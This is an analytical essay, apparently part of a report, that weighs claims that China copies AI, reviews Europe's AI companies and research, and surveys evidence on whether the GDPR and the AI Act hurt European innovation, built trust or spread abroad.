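Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) provides more systematic evidence on frontier innovation in AI, chips and quantum computing. It ranks the United States first overall, with China narrowing the gap and now excelling in chip fabrication, AI for video and audio, and aerial vision. China lags most in quantum computing. It uses the word "replication" about Europe rather than China, and describes Europe's replication as too slow.

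Accusations of copying now centre on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions and uses its replies as training examples, which is much cheaper than discovering the same behaviour from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. ChinaTechNews reports that by July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was raising concerns about how developers had built China's open models.

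Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but the numbers are specific, and distillation on that scale would be copying by any ordinary standard. Distillation does not account for everything, though. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as a reply to OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek borrowed the goal, but much of the method it published was its own work. It described rewarding the model for reaching correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply collect it.

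American companies build on Chinese models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, so they had no motive to flatter the Chinese developers.

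"China replicates" fairly described much of Chinese technology twenty years ago and still fits part of what Chinese AI developers do, but it is out of date as a summary. Gul reckons that perceptions of China tend to lag reality by about five years. The Italian commentator Giuliano Noci says more bluntly, in *La capacità adattiva cinese e il ritardo Ue* (2026), that the imitative China of Western imagination no longer exists, and he compares Europe to a "regulatory mammoth".

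### European companies and European research

Europe has one internationally known developer of large general-purpose models, Mistral AI. In *Anatomy of a Meme*, Paolanti (2025) responds to a cartoon in which China and the United States fight in a bar while the EU sits apart, reading yet another document about AI. He names Mistral alongside two German companies, Aleph Alpha and DeepL, which he describes as specialists in narrower applications. The cartoon is unfair to Mistral, which released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026. Still, Mistral is not one of the three leading developers, and it also borrows from other developers' designs. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who compares the designs of language models, found that Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, had nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3.

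Europe is much stronger further down the supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers use to print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. American AI labs therefore depend on Dutch machines with German mirrors. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, has this sort of dependence in mind when he calls Europe a "coproducer of U.S. technology". ASML also relied on the United States, where national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme-ultraviolet lithography that ASML turned into a product.

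In AI, American companies have more often turned European research into products. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich and Lugano, published the long short-term memory network, which lets a program carry information across a long sequence of words. Google later built its translation service on it. DeepMind was a London start-up until Google bought it in 2014, when Britain was still in the EU, and its successor, Google DeepMind, now makes Gemini. Treating Gemini as an example of "the US innovates" therefore counts a good deal of British work as American. There are exceptions, such as Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, founded by several of the researchers in Munich and Heidelberg who developed the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

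Companies also leave Europe. According to Ménégaux, 30 percent of the unicorns (private start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, often to the United States. He adds that Europe has created no company worth more than €100 billion in the last fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. Merli's counterexamples, which include Spotify, Revolut and Klarna, show that Europeans can build global technology firms, but none of these three makes its money by developing AI models.

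*Income, sovereignty, and cohesion* (Herbertson, Lee et al., 2026) describes Europe's weakness as a deficit in "first mover innovation", because the United States and, increasingly, China have produced the breakthrough technologies of the latest industrial revolution. This claim is narrower than saying that Europe only regulates, and the evidence supports it better. Vision's advice is, in effect, that Europe should replicate more. It says Europe should stop chasing the Americans on large language models and do what China did in the first decade of this century, when it used foreign inventions to transform its own economy. Europe could, for example, adapt existing technology into specialised models for Italy's slow courts, or use AI to raise productivity in farming and food.

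## Did regulation put Europe behind in AI, and did it bring what was promised?

The retort only lists what each power does, but people who quote it usually mean that Europe fell behind because it regulates. Supporters of the third way also make causal claims. They expect rules to make people trust AI, trust to make them use it, and other countries to adopt Europe's rules. Researchers know more about the drawbacks of rules than about their benefits, and most of what they know comes from the GDPR, which has applied long enough for them to study its effects.

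### How a rule can stop a product

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) explains how a privacy law can keep new apps off the market. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of developing it. A privacy law raises that cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowers the expected revenue. Suppose a developer expects an app to earn €50,000 and cost €40,000 to build. If compliance adds €8,000 and weaker advertising takes away €5,000, the developer expects €45,000 in revenue against €48,000 in costs and drops the idea. Most such apps would have failed anyway, but developers are bad at predicting hits, so some of the abandoned apps would have become popular.

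Legal advice and paperwork cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so these costs burden start-ups most. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made this point in *The future of European competitiveness*, the 2024 report he wrote at von der Leyen's request. In a passage that Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reproduces, he argued that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI. He added that the firms that can afford to comply are larger and often come from outside the EU.

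Investors may hold back if they cannot tell what a law requires, or if they expect 27 national authorities to enforce it differently.

### What the GDPR did to investment, apps and data

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared the change in the EU after the GDPR with the change in the United States over the same period, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of EU deals fell 26.1 percent relative to the number in the United States. The relative drop was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

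These are relative declines, so anything else that favoured American start-ups in 2018, such as that year's corporate tax cut, could have contributed. But the three economists found similar declines when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, and the declines were largest for the firms most exposed to the law. That makes the GDPR a likely cause, at least in the first year.

Jin and Wagman later studied which investors had pulled back. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that in data-dependent industries, European financing rounds with American investors and no EU partner fell 19.2 percent in relative terms. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, adds that deals by EU investors did not fall significantly and that the American retreat eased over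 time. Uncertainty explains this pattern better than damage to the start-ups' prospects does, since a fund in California finds it harder than one in Berlin to judge what a European regulator will do. If the law had ruined those prospects, local investors should have left too.

The same summary puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. Herbertson and colleagues estimate that venture investment in 2024 was about $215 billion in the United States and $45 billion in Europe. The loss equals roughly 1 percent of that gap, though the figures come from different years.

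Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and reported that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and cut launches of new apps by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that the law prevented successful apps as well as low-quality ones.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) casts doubt on the size of this effect. According to the reply, Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of its stock in the quarters before the law and another tenth in the quarters after. Apple's store is the obvious control group, so the figure of one third is probably far too high. The law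 did have some effect, however. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen's team, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses better data, drawn from seven years of records at a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less computing. The paper estimates that the law raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average, and by less for larger firms, which supports Draghi's complaint. But data is a small part of what most companies spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Across the industries studied, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year. The estimate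 excludes any effect on innovation and the benefits of privacy.

### From the GDPR to the AI Act

These results may not apply to AI. Almost every company holds personal data, whereas the AI Act puts few duties on most uses of AI, so it should burden fewer firms. But a company that trains models needs far more data than a typical manufacturer, so a 22 percent rise in the cost of data would hurt it more.

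The GDPR also applies to AI directly, and has probably delayed more AI products in Europe than the AI Act has. People who blame the AI Act for such delays are therefore often blaming the wrong law. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year after Ireland's regulator objected in June 2024. Apple blamed a different law, the EU's competition rules for platforms, when it withheld its AI features that summer.

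Research on the AI Act itself has so far measured reactions to its announcement, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding over six years. It found no sustained, significant change after the announcement, though one data set showed a difference between EU and non-EU averages. This is mildly reassuring, but medical device makers have until August 2028 to comply, and many may not have reacted yet.

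Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, go further and argue that AI patenting did well under the Act. European applications for core AI patents grew by 98 percent, against 79 percent for American ones. But they compare the average for 2016 to 2020 with 2021 alone. The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, so much of the research behind that year's applications must be older. They also find that AI patents rose along with the number of EU policy documents on AI, and infer that companies responded to the signal. This is only a correlation, and AI patents also rose steeply in countries without such documents.

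Evidence on the other side is no stronger. The App Association, a trade group that accuses Europe of a "regulate first, innovate later" approach, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had not. Companies' accounts of their burdens deserve some caution, especially when a lobby group collects them.

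OpenEvidence, an AI tool that helps doctors make clinical decisions, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company says it cannot realistically meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy*, which reports that 42 percent of American physicians use the tool. European doctors therefore lost a popular product because of duties that had not yet started. Nobody knows whether its absence has harmed or protected their patients.

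### Fragmented markets, thin capital and other laws

Bradford offers the best-known alternative explanation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she accepts that the United States leads but attributes this to deeper features of its legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to replicate. She points to Europe's fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and weaker record in attracting foreign talent. If she is right, scrapping Europe's digital rules might not be enough to produce a company like Google.

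Draghi blamed regulation too, but as one cause among several. The Centre for European Reform (2024) notes that he also wanted to remove cross-border barriers and deepen capital markets to increase high-risk investment. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries have the same effect as a tariff of 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. It inferred these figures from how little EU countries trade with one another compared with American states. The figures therefore include the effects of differences in language and taste, so no reform would bring them to zero.

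Herbertson and colleagues cite IMF figures showing that European venture investment averaged 0.3 percent of GDP over the decade to 2024, less than a third of the American level. They think investment is low mainly because Europe has too few start-ups able to grow quickly enough to attract it. Strict dismissal rules make it expensive to close a failed project, and restructuring can cost six to ten times as much as in the United States. Much American innovation also happens in metropolitan areas of six to ten million people, and Europe has almost none of that size between London and Paris and its many smaller cities.

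Tomić and Dragičević use data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how much different factors contribute to the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP. Fragmented capital markets account for 51 percent, the mix of industries for 48 percent and public research funding for 34 percent. Regulation accounts for about 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap.

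The 2 percent figure favours supporters of EU rules, but it is weak evidence about the effects of the GDPR or the AI Act because it is based on an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers things like licences and state ownership. The paper's evidence also can't rule out a brain drain, contrary to its claim, because it compares where inventors live with where the company applying for the patent is based. A French researcher who has moved to California therefore counts as an American inventor.

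Bradford argues that digital law deserves little of the blame, but dismissal rules, bankruptcy codes and 27 sets of securities law are regulation too. Critics can therefore still argue that Europe regulates the wrong things or does so 27 times over. On that view, a single AI Act might even help, since without it each country could pass a different law, as American companies now complain their states are doing.

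### Which came first?

Digital rules seem unlikely to have caused the original gap, because it existed before Europe's rules became strict. In 2003, fifteen years before the GDPR applied, the United States already had almost twice as many computing and communications firms among its top research spenders as Europe, according to Herbertson and colleagues. European internet law was fairly permissive then. A directive from 2000 shielded websites from liability for user content they did not know about, and fines under the 1995 data protection directive were usually small.

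In AI, too, others had built their lead before the AI Act existed, so the Act cannot have caused that lead. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act's first bans applied only in February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape*.

Nearly all the widening of the transatlantic gap in research spending came after the GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević write that the gap grew steadily from 0.82 percentage points of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, without speeding up when any of the rules arrived. But their own averages put it at 0.80 points in 2015–17 and 1.22 in 2019–22. This does not show that the GDPR was the cause, since European research spending rose too and American technology companies were investing heavily in cloud computing and AI. Still, critics of regulation can fairly say that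 the timing does not rule out an effect from some European rules.

Their better argument is that rules that did not create the gap could still make it harder for Europe to catch up, and investors could take the AI Act into account from April 2021, when the draft was published. Vestbee's *EU AI Act takes effect, and startups push back* (2025) reports that founders, including those of fast-growing firms like Mistral, warned that the law could damage competitiveness and drive talent abroad. Yet in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for its models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. One deal proves little, but the law evidently did not prevent Europe's leading model developer from raising money.

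### Has regulation made people trust AI?

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. This is the best evidence that the EU's approach has earned it a good reputation. Still, only the AI Act's first bans applied at the time, and few respondents can have known them in detail, so the answers may reflect what people think of the three powers in general.

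The Commission's theory requires people to trust regulators, to trust AI itself because of the rules, and then to use it more. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 percent in advanced ones, and that people in emerging economies also used it more. Trust and use are therefore linked, but it isn't clear that law is the reason. People in China, which has strict rules, were among the keenest users, but so were people in India and Nigeria, which had no general AI law. Use may also increase trust, since people tend to trust a tool more when they have used it and found it helpful.

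AI adoption varies widely among EU countries even though the same AI Act applies to them all, which suggests that factors other than regulation affect it. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania. Digital skills, company size and money probably explain most of that difference.

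Defenders of the third way can answer that nobody has yet tried their theory where it matters most, because the EU has postponed the rules for uses such as assessing job applications and reading medical scans. People may need a law to reassure them before they accept software in these roles, though they hardly need one for a spam filter.

### Has the world followed the AI Act?

Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, which happens when companies find it easier to apply one standard everywhere or when other governments copy the law. The GDPR is the usual example. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data privacy laws by early 2022, though most of those laws were older than the GDPR.

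A few governments have followed the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" systems that resemble the EU's high-risk ones, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Vietnam passed a law based on levels of risk in December 2025. Others rejected or abandoned similar rules. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025, and the minister for AI later said it would not return in the same form. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Japan chose a law without penalties.

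Companies have been more willing to comply, at least on paper. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps makers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. By the start of August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer signed. The safety chapter was not a big change for the American signatories, since several had already published their own policies for testing dangerous capabilities. Signing shows that they want to sell in Europe, but not that the code changed how they build models for other markets.

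Companies can also keep Europe separate, which is the reverse of a Brussels effect and is easier with software than with most physical goods. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model that handles images as well as text, gave no rights to developers based in the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article on the Act, says it is too soon to measure the law's global influence, but gives reasons in both the AI market and the Act itself to expect less than enthusiasts do. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece, fairly argues in the Act's defence that a law should be judged by whether it protects people, which imitation abroad does not prove.

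### Has Europe become less dependent?

Europe's record on independence is poor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold more than two thirds of the European market for cloud infrastructure, according to Herbertson and colleagues. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed about level. The fall began just before the GDPR began to apply, but it is hard to attribute to the law because the American companies were spending many times more on data centres than their European rivals. Europe also depends on American companies for AI models, as Europeans found in June 2026 when they lost access to Claude Fable.

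The AI Act could not have prevented that. It lets the EU set conditions for models sold in Europe, but it cannot force a foreign company to sell one or a foreign government to allow the sale. Herbertson and colleagues warn that a region that regulates and uses technology but does not supply it is exposed to economic coercion. They want AI law to address specific harms rather than general ones, and they want much larger public investment.

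Other EU laws address dependence more directly. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Leaving Amazon would then be cheaper for a hospital or a ministry, provided a European company can offer the computing power and AI models it needs.
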